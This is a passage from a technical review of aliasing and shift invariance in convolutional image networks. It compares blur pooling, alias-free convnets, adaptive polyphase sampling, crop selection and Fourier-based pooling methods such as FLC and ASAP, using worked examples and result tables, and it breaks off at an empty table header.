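Unlike fixed blur filters, adaptive filters aren't guaranteed to be low-pass, even if their weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A filter with all its weight at the centre leaves the map unchanged, and the weights (1, 0, 1)/2 pass the alternating pattern at full strength, with its sign reversed. Changing the weights from one position to the next can also create new fine detail. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the extra trainable layers increase the network's capacity, so a gain in accuracy may not come from reduced aliasing.

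Later comparisons of adaptive and fixed filters disagree. On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues measured a consistency of 91.5% with adaptive filters and 86.2% with fixed ones. Adaptive filters did little to stabilize Ghildyal and Liu's similarity program, which changed its choice in 2.6% to 3.0% of cases, about as often as without any filter.

### Retests

Several independent tests confirm that fixed blurs can make networks more stable. Ghildyal and Liu found that adding them to the pooling layers reduced the rate of changed choices from 3.0% to 0.7% with VGG-16 and from 2.7% to 0.8% with ResNet-18. Mouton and colleagues added the five-weight filter to their small networks and measured how similar the outputs stayed under shifts of up to 10 pixels. At a total stride of 4, the similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.38 to 0.65 on MNIST. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10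 and barely changed on MNIST. But in a CIFAR-10 network without strides, the blur reduced the similarity from 0.63 to 0.52.

Azulay and Weiss considered blurring less effective than Zhang did. They tested ImageNet networks with Zhang's five-weight filter on small photographs placed on a black background. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for unfiltered PyTorch networks. This reduction of roughly a fifth is similar to the one Zhang measured for ResNet50, so the papers differ more in their conclusions than in their results.

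With ordinary crops, the filtered networks were stable on pictures that closely resembled the training set, but a one-pixel shift changed the prediction for up to 20% of the least typical pictures. Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining instability to later nonlinear steps and give an example in which a ReLU undoes the effect of a blur.

In 2021, Vasconcelos and colleagues recommended blur filters as a standard component of convolutional networks. A year later, Grabinski and colleagues wrote that common networks still subsampled without protection against aliasing.

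Grabinski and colleagues found no improvement when they tested blur pooling. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its consistency was 86.48% without a filter and 86.19% with blur pooling, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy was almost the same, at 94.8% and 95.0%. They suggest that blur pooling may suit larger images, such as those in ImageNet. But Zhang's largest gains came from CIFAR-10, so image size can't be the whole explanation.

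Zhang tested a VGG13, which downsamples only by max pooling, whereas Grabinski and colleagues tested a ResNet, which downsamples mainly by strided convolutions. Zhang's test also ruled out border effects. These are unlikely to explain most of the instability in Grabinski and colleagues' test, because their own method, which removes high frequencies with a Fourier transform, reached a consistency of 94.5%. Blur pooling did not make their network more stable, although better downsampling evidently could.

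*UNet-AF* (2026) reports a more recent negative result for blur pooling. It describes a network for sharpening blurred pictures in which every layer limits aliasing, so shifting the input shifts the output with very little error. Replacing any one type of layer with a version prone to aliasing worsened this equivariance by about 40 decibels, making the error roughly 100 times as large. Blur pooling, with or without a maximum taken first, did as badly as ordinary max pooling.

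This test is much stricter than checking whether the predicted class changes, because even a small alias counts as an error. Short filters leave many such aliases. At the new Nyquist limit of 1/4 cycle per pixel, the three-weight filter still passes half of a wave's amplitude and the five-weight filter passes a quarter. Wider filters leave less aliasing.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) warn in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* that too much blurring can remove the details that distinguish classes. They combine a smooth low-pass filter with a sampling grid that follows the largest value in the feature map, so the grid moves with the picture. Their method gave the same class after every circular shift they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated handwritten digits.

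## Networks built for exact shift invariance

A network with blur pooling is still sensitive to shifts because the layers after the pooling are nonlinear. Researchers have found two ways to remove the remaining sensitivity to circular shifts. One prevents aliasing from the activation functions as well as from strided downsampling. The other leaves the aliasing in place but chooses the sampling grid based on the feature map's content, so the grid moves with the image.

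### How activations cause aliasing

Azulay and Weiss give another example of a ReLU undoing the effect of a blur. After blurring and subsampling, two shifted copies of a row become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the sums become 0 and 1. (Their table has a 6 where the 1 should be, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) They found a similar example for the ideal low-pass filter, so a better blur would not solve the problem.

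A network that is invariant to whole-pixel shifts of the picture because it has no aliasing must handle fractional shifts in its deeper layers. After one layer with a stride of 2, shifting the picture by one pixel moves the feature map by only half a position, and after five such layers, by 1/32 of a position. An activation treats every value separately, so it is exactly equivariant to whole-position shifts of its own input, but this does not guarantee equivariance to fractional shifts.

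Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, define a fractional shift using the sampling theorem. The values in a row determine exactly one curve with no frequencies at or above the Nyquist limit. Shifting the row by half a pixel means moving that curve by half a pixel and sampling it again.

Activations break equivariance to these shifts by adding frequencies that the grid cannot represent. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

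cos²(2πfn) = 1/2 + 1/2 · cos(2π · 2f · n).

Multiplying waves adds or subtracts their frequencies, so a polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency in a map to at most d times its original value. A ReLU has no such limit because of its sharp corner at zero. It turns a continuous cosine wave of height 1 into a sum that includes a wave at twice the frequency with a height of 0.21, one at four times the frequency with a height of 0.04, and so on without end. On a sampled map, the waves above the Nyquist limit fold back to lower frequencies, even though the activation discards no samples.

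A ReLU can make the sum of a row depend on shifts smaller than a pixel. For example, the row 1, 0, −1, 0 samples a wave at 1/4 cycle per pixel, and shifting the wave by half a pixel gives 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71. Both rows add up to 0. After a ReLU, the first adds up to 1 and the second to 1.41, because the ReLU creates a component at four times the original frequency, which aliases to zero frequency. Squaring the values instead gives a sum of 2 for both rows.

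### Upsampling around the activation

In 2021, Karras and colleagues proposed a way to reduce this aliasing in networks that generate images, where it can make textures stick to fixed pixel positions while the objects move. Their method wraps each activation in three other steps:

1. Interpolate the feature map onto a finer grid.
2. Apply the activation to every value on that grid.
3. Remove the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent.
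4. Subsample back to the original grid.

The finer grid has a higher Nyquist limit, so fewer of the new frequencies fold. In the example above, the sum after a plain ReLU varies between 1 and 1.41, depending on the fractional shift. On a grid twice as fine, it varies only between 1.21 and 1.31.

For a polynomial, a modest amount of upsampling removes the problem entirely. Take the Nyquist limit of the original grid as 1, so that the polynomial's output contains frequencies up to d. On a grid U times finer, frequency d folds to 2U − d. If this is at least 1, every alias falls in the range that the filter removes in the third step. The condition is therefore

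U ≥ (d + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 for a polynomial of degree 2. No finite U is enough for a ReLU.

The remaining error for a ReLU can still be small. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba approximate it by a polynomial of degree 4,

ReLU(t) ≈ t/2 + (9 + 18t² − t⁴) / (24√(2π)),

with a mean squared error below 1% for normally distributed inputs. They prove that treating the ReLU as if it were this polynomial leaves an aliasing error of at most twice the approximation error. They use such activations as a defence against adversarial perturbations, where they consider even a small error risky because an attacker can choose inputs with unusually strong high frequencies.

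### The alias-free convnet

Michaeli and colleagues built AFC, the modified ConvNeXt from the one-pixel tests, by replacing every layer that causes aliasing. Its convolutions wrap around at the edges. Before each subsampling step, an ideal low-pass filter removes high frequencies through a Fourier transform. The activation is a polynomial,

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

with separate trainable coefficients for each feature map. It replaces the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and training starts from coefficients that imitate the GELU.

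Polynomials are unusual activations because large inputs produce very large outputs, which can make training unstable. Shallow networks with polynomial activations can't approximate every function, although sufficiently deep ones can. Michaeli and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the scale of the values entering the activations, so they had to search for a suitable scale.

ConvNeXt's normalisation layers also needed changes. They divide the values at each position by their own standard deviation, a nonlinear operation that causes aliasing. AFC divides the whole layer's output by a single number instead.

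The other change is to the first layer, which has a stride of 4 and no activation before it. Adding a low-pass filter there would amount to blurring the photograph, since a convolution can't restore what the filter removes. Michaeli and colleagues therefore inserted an activation, which can shift some of the fine detail to lower frequencies before the filter removes the rest. To avoid upsampling at full resolution, they replaced x² with the product of x and a filtered copy of x that contains frequencies only up to 3/4 of the Nyquist limit. The product contains frequencies up to 7/4 of the limit. Those above the limit alias to no lower than 1/4 of it, which is the cutoff of the following filter, so the filter removes them.

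They added the changes one at a time and retrained the network on ImageNet after each. Consistency is measured under random circular shifts, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with circular convolutions | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| + polynomial activations | 81.8 | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| + ideal filter before subsampling | 79.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
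| + activation before the first stride | 81.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| + alias-free normalisation | 80.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| + upsampling around activations (AFC) | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that blurring before strides is not enough. The network in the second-to-last row filters perfectly before every stride, yet 3% of random shifts still change its prediction. Upsampling around the activations eliminates these changes.

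AFC is 1.1 points less accurate than the original network. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the normalisation layers, since dividing each position by a different number may have been a useful extra nonlinearity in the original network. AFC is more accurate when a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every shift in a set. Across whole-pixel shifts of up to 31 pixels in each direction, the original network's accuracy fell to 76.6%, and adding half-pixel positions lowered it to 73.7%, while AFC's accuracy stayed at 81.0%.

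Such a guarantee also holds for unfamiliar images. The longer version of *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) repeats the test with fractional shifts on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The shifts did not affect AFC's accuracy, but they lowered the accuracy of networks without the guarantee, and did so more as the corruption became more severe.

These networks need much more computation. *Alias-Free Convnets* reports 418 hours of training on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for the original network, and 9.2 milliseconds to classify a picture, compared with 1.4. Most of the extra time goes into upsampling and downsampling around the activations. Karras and colleagues combined these steps into one specialised program and reported that it made training about ten times faster, so better software might remove much of the extra time.

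The proof assumes circular shifts and ideal interpolation. Ideal interpolation roughly matches how real images shift, because a camera's lens blurs the scene before the sensor samples it, but most cameras then process the image in nonlinear ways. Circular shifts are realistic when the background is uniform, as in many retinal scans, or when a panoramic camera turns.

### Transformers and image restoration

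Michaeli and Soudry extended the method to XCiT, the transformer with convolutional first layers. They filtered before each stride in those layers, upsampled before the activation functions and downsampled after them, and removed the positional encoding. In a small test network, removing the encoding alone raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

Attention needs no repair in XCiT because it compares feature maps instead of positions. The queries Q, keys K and values V are tables with a row for each position and a column for each feature map. After scaling the columns of Q and K to the same length, the layer computes

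V · softmax(KᵀQ / τ),

where τ is a learned number. Each entry of KᵀQ comes from multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the results. If both maps shift by the same amount, the sum stays the same, even for a fractional shift, because the changes in phase cancel in the Fourier transform. The softmax therefore acts only on numbers that shifts don't affect, and the output is a weighted sum of maps that move with the picture.

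The modified XCiT-Small had an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the original. Its consistency rose from 91.4% to 99.5% for whole-pixel circular shifts and from 89.8% to 99.4% for half-pixel ones. Training took 487 hours instead of 69.

The guarantee is not exact because Michaeli and Soudry kept the GELU. In the smaller XCiT-Nano, replacing the GELU with polynomials raised whole-pixel consistency from 98.8% to 99.7% but reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Keeping the GELU only in the first, convolutional stage recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. They suggest that this stage is too shallow to compensate for the limited range of functions a polynomial can express.

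The alias-free XCiT-Small was slightly more accurate than the original on three smaller datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs) when training started from ImageNet weights. When training started from scratch, it was less accurate on all three, by up to 1.9 points.

The image-sharpening network in *UNet-AF* uses similar changes. They reduced the equivariance error by a factor of about 150 and slightly improved the sharpened images, but slowed the network from 2,114 to 290 images per second. A version with shorter filters processed 552 images per second but lost much of the gain in equivariance.

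Polynomials failed here too, producing output that was barely closer to the sharp original than the blurred input was. Equivariance was also worse than with a filtered GELU, even though polynomials should cause no aliasing. *UNet-AF* suggests that squaring amplifies small numerical errors from earlier layers. So far, AFC is the only one of the three designs in which polynomials have worked well. A smooth activation with upsampling is slightly less consistent but seems easier to use in other networks.

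### Choosing the grid from the content

Ordinary subsampling with a stride of 2 always keeps the even positions, whatever they contain. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling instead. It splits a row into its possible subsamplings, called polyphase components, and keeps the one with the largest norm, a measure of overall size such as the square root of the sum of squares.

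For example, the row 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1, 2 has 1, 2, 3, 1 in its even positions, counting from 0, and 4, 0, 5, 2 in its odd positions. The sums of squares are 15 and 45, so the layer keeps 4, 0, 5, 2. The table shows the effect of circular shifts to the right on this row.

| Shift | Row | Ordinary subsampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 5, 2 |
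| 1 | 2, 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1 | 2, 4, 0, 5 | 2, 4, 0, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 0, 5 |

Ordinary subsampling gives sums of 7, 11 and 7. With adaptive sampling, the sum is always 11, because a circular shift only swaps the two components and moves their values around. Neither change affects a component's norm, so the layer selects the same values in their new positions.

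The output moved by a full place after the first one-pixel shift and not at all after the second, so it doesn't move smoothly with the input. The follow-up, *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), notes that the layer is therefore not shift equivariant in the usual sense. This doesn't matter for a classifier, because the layers between the adaptive ones apply the same operation at every position, later adaptive layers again select the same values, and the global average doesn't depend on where those values are.

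At a stride of s, a two-dimensional map has s² components, so a stride of 2 gives four. The method selects the same component for every feature map in a layer, which keeps the maps aligned. It needs far less computation than AFC. In tests by Michaeli and colleagues, ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling had the same accuracy as the original, 82.1%, and its consistency under whole-pixel circular shifts was 99.998%, with numerical errors accounting for the remaining 0.002%. Training took only 11% longer.

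Adaptive sampling does not remove aliasing. Suppose a row has a constant value of 1 plus an alternating pattern of +e and −e. One component is then 1 + e everywhere, and the other is 1 − e. For a small positive e, the layer always keeps the 1 + e component. A one-pixel shift no longer changes the output, but the alternating pattern still becomes a uniform increase of e, as it can with ordinary subsampling. A low-pass filter would return 1 with or without the shift.

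Fractional shifts expose this remaining aliasing. If the row moves by half a pixel, the samples fall where the ripple crosses zero, so the output drops from 1 + e to 1. In the same tests, ConvNeXt's consistency for half-pixel shifts was 93.2% with adaptive sampling and 92.0% without it. When Michaeli and colleagues searched many fractional shifts for one that caused an error, accuracy fell to 76.3% with adaptive sampling, below the 77.8% of the unmodified network. Camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels, so invariance to whole-pixel shifts covers few of the shifts that occur when a camera moves.

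### Learned and centred grids

Choosing the component with the largest norm is convenient, but any scoring rule works if shifting the values within a component doesn't change its score. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the norm with a small network trained together with the classifier. The paper points out that invariance alone is useless, since a network that always outputs zero is also invariant.

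In *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain that the scoring network uses only convolutions with a stride of 1, followed by global pooling, so its scores don't depend on position. Training requires gradients, so during training a smooth, randomised approximation called the Gumbel softmax replaces the hard choice of the highest score. For networks that output an image, a matching upsampling layer puts the values back on the grid positions they came from.

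Gabot and colleagues adapted the method to radar images, in which every pixel is a complex number. The scores must be real numbers, so the network also has to convert complex values into real ones. When a small trained network did the conversion, learned selection classified 85.0% of the images correctly, compared with 82.0% for adaptive sampling and 81.6% for blur pooling. When the conversion used only the magnitude of each number, accuracy was 76.4%, the lowest of all the methods. Both versions of learned selection were fully consistent under circular shifts.

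Singh and colleagues' Gaussian-Hermite sampling also fixes the position of the output. It finds the largest value in a feature map and centres on it a set of smooth wave patterns that fade with distance. It then measures how strongly the map matches each pattern and uses these measurements to build a smaller map in which the largest value always has the same position. A circular shift moves the largest value and the patterns together, so the smaller map doesn't change. The proof assumes a single largest value. Singh and colleagues saw no ties in their experiments and suggest comparing the surrounding values if one occurs.

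In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.5% with Gaussian-Hermite sampling, 94.5% with adaptive sampling, 94.3% with blur pooling and 92.0% with none of them. But in ResNet-20, Gaussian-Hermite and adaptive sampling both reached about 91.7%. When the layer was tested alone, these two methods took about ten times as long as max pooling. Gaussian-Hermite sampling also reduces aliasing because its patterns act as a low-pass filter, but the proof of its shift invariance covers only circular shifts by whole pixels.

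### Why the guarantees weaken for crop shifts

No classifier can guarantee the same correct answer for every crop shift, because the object itself may leave the frame.

A narrow strip of new content can affect values beyond the edge where it enters. AFC's convolutions wrap around, so the strip also affects values at the opposite edge, and AFC's Fourier filters spread a faint effect across the whole map. In adaptive sampling, the new pixels change the norms of the components. If two norms are nearly equal, the layer may switch from one component to the other and replace every value in the smaller map. Gaussian-Hermite sampling should have a similar weakness when the strip contains a new largest value.

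The alias-free design still helps with crop shifts. When Michaeli and colleagues searched for the most damaging crop shift of up to ten pixels in each direction, AFC's accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the circular ConvNeXt's and 2 points higher than with adaptive sampling. The standard ConvNeXt, which pads its feature maps with zeros, had the lowest accuracy. But crop shifts can change AFC's predictions and, more often, its representation, as the one-pixel tests showed.

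### Selecting a crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss address crop shifts without changing the network. Two slightly shifted views of a scene share most of their smaller crops. If a program picks the same crop from both, the classifier receives identical pixels and must give the same answer. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every crop of a fixed size and passes the highest-scoring one to an ordinary classifier. The chosen crop must also score higher than its eight neighbours and can't lie at the edge of the range of crop positions.

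The score must depend only on the pixels in the crop, but it doesn't have to identify the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed table of random weights, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has positive weights at the centre and negative ones around it, so it tends to favour distinct regions.

For an image of n × n pixels and crops of k × k, there are N = n − k + 1 possible crop positions in each direction. If the view can shift by up to Δ pixels, the chance that some shift changes the output is at most

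1 − ((N − 2Δ) / (N + 2Δ))².

The proof counts the different crops in all the shifted views together. There are (N + 2Δ)² of them, and (N − 2Δ)² appear in every view. If the highest-scoring crop is one of these shared crops, the method selects it every time. Assuming that the highest score is equally likely to occur at any position, the probability that the highest-scoring crop is shared is (N − 2Δ)² / (N + 2Δ)².

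Shifman and Weiss tested the method on 224-pixel images with 140-pixel crops, so N is 85. The bound guarantees stability for (83/87)², or 91%, of pictures under one-pixel shifts, but only 42% under shifts of up to nine pixels. These figures are averages over many pictures and do not guarantee stability for any particular one. The assumption that all positions are equally likely is also an idealisation, particularly for the Mexican hat filter, but the measured stability exceeded the bound for both scores.

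The table compares the original models with the random-score version on the same 1,000 pictures used in the one-pixel tests. The last two columns give the percentage of pictures for which no one-pixel crop shift changed the result.

| Model | Accuracy | Same class, every shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 93.5 → 98.7 | 62.4 → 94.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 85.4 → 97.9 | 57.0 → 95.2 |
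| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.1 | 94.4 → 98.3 | 65.6 → 94.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 73.3 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 59.2 → 93.5 |

All four models now have a more stable representation than AFC, which keeps the same neighbour for 89.8% of pictures. Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They lose about 1.5 points, but the ConvNeXt models lose 5 or more.

The loss comes from giving the classifier a smaller part of the picture. Shifman and Weiss expect it to disappear if the method selects a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, since classifiers normally receive crops of that size. But N would then be only 33, and the guarantee for one-pixel shifts would fall to 78%. Larger shifts often change the result even with the method. For shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 kept the same neighbour for 61% of pictures with the method and 27% without it.

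The method can also handle circular shifts if the crops wrap around the edges. A circular shift then leaves the set of available crops unchanged, so the result is exactly invariant for any crop size. DINOv2 reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet with this version and 84.1% without the method, and it needed no retraining. (Shifman and Weiss's paper lists AFC at 82.1% in its comparison, but AFC's own paper gives 81.0%.) Like adaptive sampling, this version guarantees invariance only for whole-pixel shifts and does not change the aliasing inside the network.

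## Pooling in the frequency domain

Short blur kernels leave some aliasing because they combine only a few neighbouring values. A pooling layer can instead compute the Fourier transform of the whole feature map and delete the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, this made predictions much more consistent under shifts than blur pooling did, with almost no change in accuracy. But cutting off the frequencies sharply creates ripples in the feature map, and the rest of the network can still be sensitive to shifts.

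### FLC pooling step by step

Grabinski and colleagues developed FrequencyLowCut pooling, or FLC pooling, mainly to stabilise adversarial training. It halves the height and width of a feature map in four steps:

1. Compute the Fourier transform F of the map f. For M rows and N columns, F(k, l) = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ f(m, n) · e^(−2πi(km/M + ln/N)). Here k and l count a wave's cycles over the full height and width of the map, and F(k, l) is a complex number that gives the wave's strength and phase.
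2. Move the lowest frequencies, which software places in the corners of the array, to the centre.
3. Crop the array to its central half in each direction. Counting from 0, this keeps rows M/4 to 3M/4 − 1 and columns N/4 to 3N/4 − 1.
4. Undo the rearrangement and transform the cropped array F_d back into a map of M/2 × N/2 values: f_d(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ F_d(k, l) · e^(2πi(km/(M/2) + ln/(N/2))).

Grabinski and colleagues divide by the number of positions in both formulas, but one division is enough to leave a constant map unchanged. (The name refers to cutting out the low frequencies in order to keep them. In audio, a low-cut filter does the opposite.)

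This procedure, which crops the spectrum, gives the same result as an ideal low-pass filter followed by subsampling. At a stride of 2, the formula for the spectrum after subsampling has a single alias term, which contains only frequencies above 1/4 cycle per original pixel. An ideal filter sets these to zero, leaving X(f/2)/2. X(f/2) is the central half of the original spectrum, which is the part that cropping keeps. The factor of 1/2 disappears when each spectrum is divided by its own number of positions.

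Blurring cannot do this, even with very wide kernels. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian blur is another Gaussian, which never reaches zero, so some aliasing always remains, as Grabinski and colleagues point out. The ideal filter normally needs an infinitely wide kernel. On a finite map, however, the Fourier transform treats opposite edges as neighbours, so the equivalent kernel only has to be as wide as the map. For a row of eight values, the kernel's weights are 0.375 at the centre, then 0.30, 0.125, −0.05 and −0.125 at distances of one to four pixels.

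### The component at the Nyquist limit

The row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the dense maximum from the earlier examples, has only four nonzero components:

| Cycles over the row, k | Frequency, cycles per pixel | F(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 and −2 | 1/4 and −1/4 | −0.25 each |
| 4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

The mean is 0.75, and all the detail is at or above the new Nyquist limit of 1/4. In the text of their paper, Grabinski and colleagues keep only frequencies strictly below 1/4, which also removes the waves exactly at the limit. Only the mean remains, so the output is 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

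The crop gives a different output. After centring, the array holds the components for k = −4 to 3, and the crop keeps the central half, −2 to 1. This includes the component at −2 but not the matching component at 2, so the output is 0.75 − 0.25 · (−1)ᵐ, or 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1.

Shifting the original row by one pixel changes the component at −2 from −0.25 to −0.25i. The output then contains complex numbers, and taking their real parts gives 0.75 everywhere.

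| Method | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subsampling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur with (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| FLC crop, real part | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Strict cut below 1/4 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

For this row, the crop does no better than blur pooling. The row is an extreme case, but components at the limit can matter in small maps. When an 8 × 8 map shrinks to 4 × 4, 7 of the 16 components the crop keeps (44%) are at the limit in at least one direction, compared with 7% when a 56 × 56 map shrinks to 28 × 28.

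The problem arises only when the size of the map is divisible by 4. A 14 × 14 map has no component exactly at 1/4 cycle per pixel, so the usual last step of an ImageNet classifier, from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7, avoids it. (The crop positions are then not whole numbers, and the program has to choose the central 7 × 7 block.)

### Spectral pooling and F-pooling

Rippel and colleagues introduced cropping the spectrum in 2015, before FLC pooling, and called it spectral pooling. They wanted to keep more information than max pooling does. Spectral pooling can crop to any size, so a network can shrink its maps gradually instead of halving them. The procedure also includes a separate step for frequency components without a conjugate partner.

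*Frequency Pooling* (2021) describes nearly the same operation, called F-pooling, and proves that it is optimal and shift equivariant. Both properties follow from basic facts about the Fourier transform.

Cropping is optimal for reconstructing the original map from the smaller one. Suppose a program enlarges the pooled map again by surrounding its spectrum with zeros. By Parseval's theorem, the mean squared difference between two maps equals the sum of the squared differences between their components. The enlarged map has no components at the deleted frequencies, so the error is smallest when it matches the original at all the others, as it does after cropping. In the example above, the strict cut gives a mean squared error of 3 · 0.25², or about 0.19, and no other map limited to the same frequencies gives a smaller one. Cropping isn't necessarily the best choice for a classifier, which may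 need some of the fine detail to tell classes apart.

A circular shift of d pixels in a row of N multiplies F(k) by e^(−2πikd/N) and leaves the strength of every component unchanged. Cropping doesn't alter these factors. In an output with N/2 positions, they correspond to a shift of d/2 positions, so a one-pixel shift of the input moves the output by exactly half a position. Moving values from one position to another can't produce a half-position shift, so *Frequency Pooling* pairs the pooling with a matching upsampling step and defines equivariance for the two together.

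This proof fails if there is a component exactly at the limit, because real values on the smaller grid cannot represent a half-position shift of the fastest possible wave. *Frequency Pooling* avoids this case with "odd padding", because a map with an odd number of positions has no such component.

The guarantee covers only circular shifts. Grabinski (2025) explains in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* that multiplying the spectrum of a sampled signal by a filter is equivalent to a circular convolution. A bright object at the right edge of a map can therefore affect values at the left edge. Zero-padding the map would separate the two edges but create new ones where the zeros meet the content. The equivariance of spectral pooling and FLC pooling depends on the same conditions.

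### Wavelet pooling

Wavelet pooling separates coarse and fine structure with short filters instead of a Fourier transform. A wavelet transform splits a row into a low-frequency band and a high-frequency band, both half as long as the row. The layer keeps the low-frequency band and discards the high-frequency one.

For the Haar wavelet, the simplest case, the low band contains (a + b)/√2 for each pair of neighbouring values a and b. This is average pooling multiplied by √2. Apart from the scale, it gives the same pattern for the example row as the FLC crop (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1).

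The two bands together allow perfect reconstruction of the row, but each contains aliases that cancel only when the bands are combined. Wavelet pooling discards the high band, so the aliases in the low band remain. The Haar filter has the same proportions as the weakest blur, (1, 1)/2, and lets through just as much of the detail that aliases. Longer wavelet filters can come closer to a sharp cutoff, but no finite filter can completely remove a whole range of frequencies. Wavelet pooling therefore reduces aliasing without eliminating it, and exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of the stride. The output near the borders depends on how the row is extended there.

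### Ringing

A sharp frequency cutoff creates ripples near edges, an effect called ringing. An edge is a sum of many waves, and the high-frequency waves normally cancel the ripples of the low-frequency ones, so the ripples remain when a filter removes the high frequencies. Equivalently, the ideal filter's kernel has negative weights on both sides of its centre, so the output can fall below the darkest input value or rise above the brightest.

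A row of eight zeros followed by eight ones has no component at the new Nyquist limit, so the crop and the strict cut give the same result. The table also includes ASAP, an extension of FLC pooling that aims to remove the ringing.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain subsampling | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur with (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 |
| FLC pooling | 0.25, −0.08, 0.06, −0.08, 0.75, 1.08, 0.94, 1.08 |
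| ASAP | 0.29, −0.05, 0.03, 0.00, 0.71, 1.05, 0.97, 1.00 |

The blur can't produce ripples like these because its weights are all positive. FLC pooling overshoots by about 8% of the edge's height. The ripples extend over the whole row because each output value depends on every input value. The first value is 0.25 after both the blur and FLC pooling because its neighbour across the wrapped border is a 1.

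*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* shows ringing by repeatedly shrinking a picture of a zebra and a simple heart shape. After two rounds of FLC pooling, faint copies of the outline of the zebra's head appear beside it. Ripples also appear around the heart after several rounds.

### ASAP and the Hamming window

ASAP originally stood for "aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling". The 2025 revision changed "spectral" to "sinc", after the mathematical function that describes the ripples. The method multiplies the centred spectrum by a Hamming window before cropping it:

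H(n) = α − (1 − α) · cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46.

Here n is the position in the centred array, from 0 to N, and the lowest frequency is at n = N/2. For a two-dimensional map, ASAP multiplies a vertical window by a horizontal one. Written in terms of the frequency f in cycles per pixel, the weight is

0.54 + 0.46 · cos(2πf).

A constant passes unchanged, a wave at 1/8 cycle per pixel keeps 87% of its height, and a wave at the new limit of 1/4 keeps 54%. The crop then removes everything above the limit, so the drop there is about half as large as in FLC pooling. In the example, the overshoot falls from 8% to 5%.

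ASAP is closely related to blur pooling, because multiplying a spectrum by 0.54 + 0.46 · cos(2πf) is equivalent to blurring the map with the weights 0.23, 0.54, 0.23, which are almost the same as Zhang's (1, 2, 1)/4. In effect, ASAP applies this blur and then FLC pooling. The blur weakens coarse detail that the smaller grid could have represented exactly. For example, a wave at 1/8 cycle per pixel both across and down keeps only 75% of its height. The reconstruction is therefore no longer optimal, but the window doesn't affect equivariance because it applies the same weights whatever the shift.

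*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* describes the ripples as gone from the heart after this change, while Grabinski writes only that the window reduces them. The calculation above supports Grabinski's wording. A window covering only the retained half of the spectrum would nearly eliminate the ripples in the example, but it would also blur both edges more.

The paper also measures how much each method changes the distribution of strength over frequencies in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average difference is 240 for FLC pooling, 185 for ASAP and 174 for max pooling, with lower values meaning less change. But the standard deviations are between 18,000 and 30,000, so these averages are only weak evidence of which method is better.

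Repeated Fourier transforms also moved the heart slightly to the right. The paper attributes the shift to numerical errors and corrects it by swapping the image's rows and columns before every other transform.

### Accuracy and computing time

On CIFAR-10, these layers hardly affect accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* reports averages over five training runs for each of four networks. FLC pooling changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.1 points, and ASAP by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. The results for ImageNet vary more:

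| Network | Original | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
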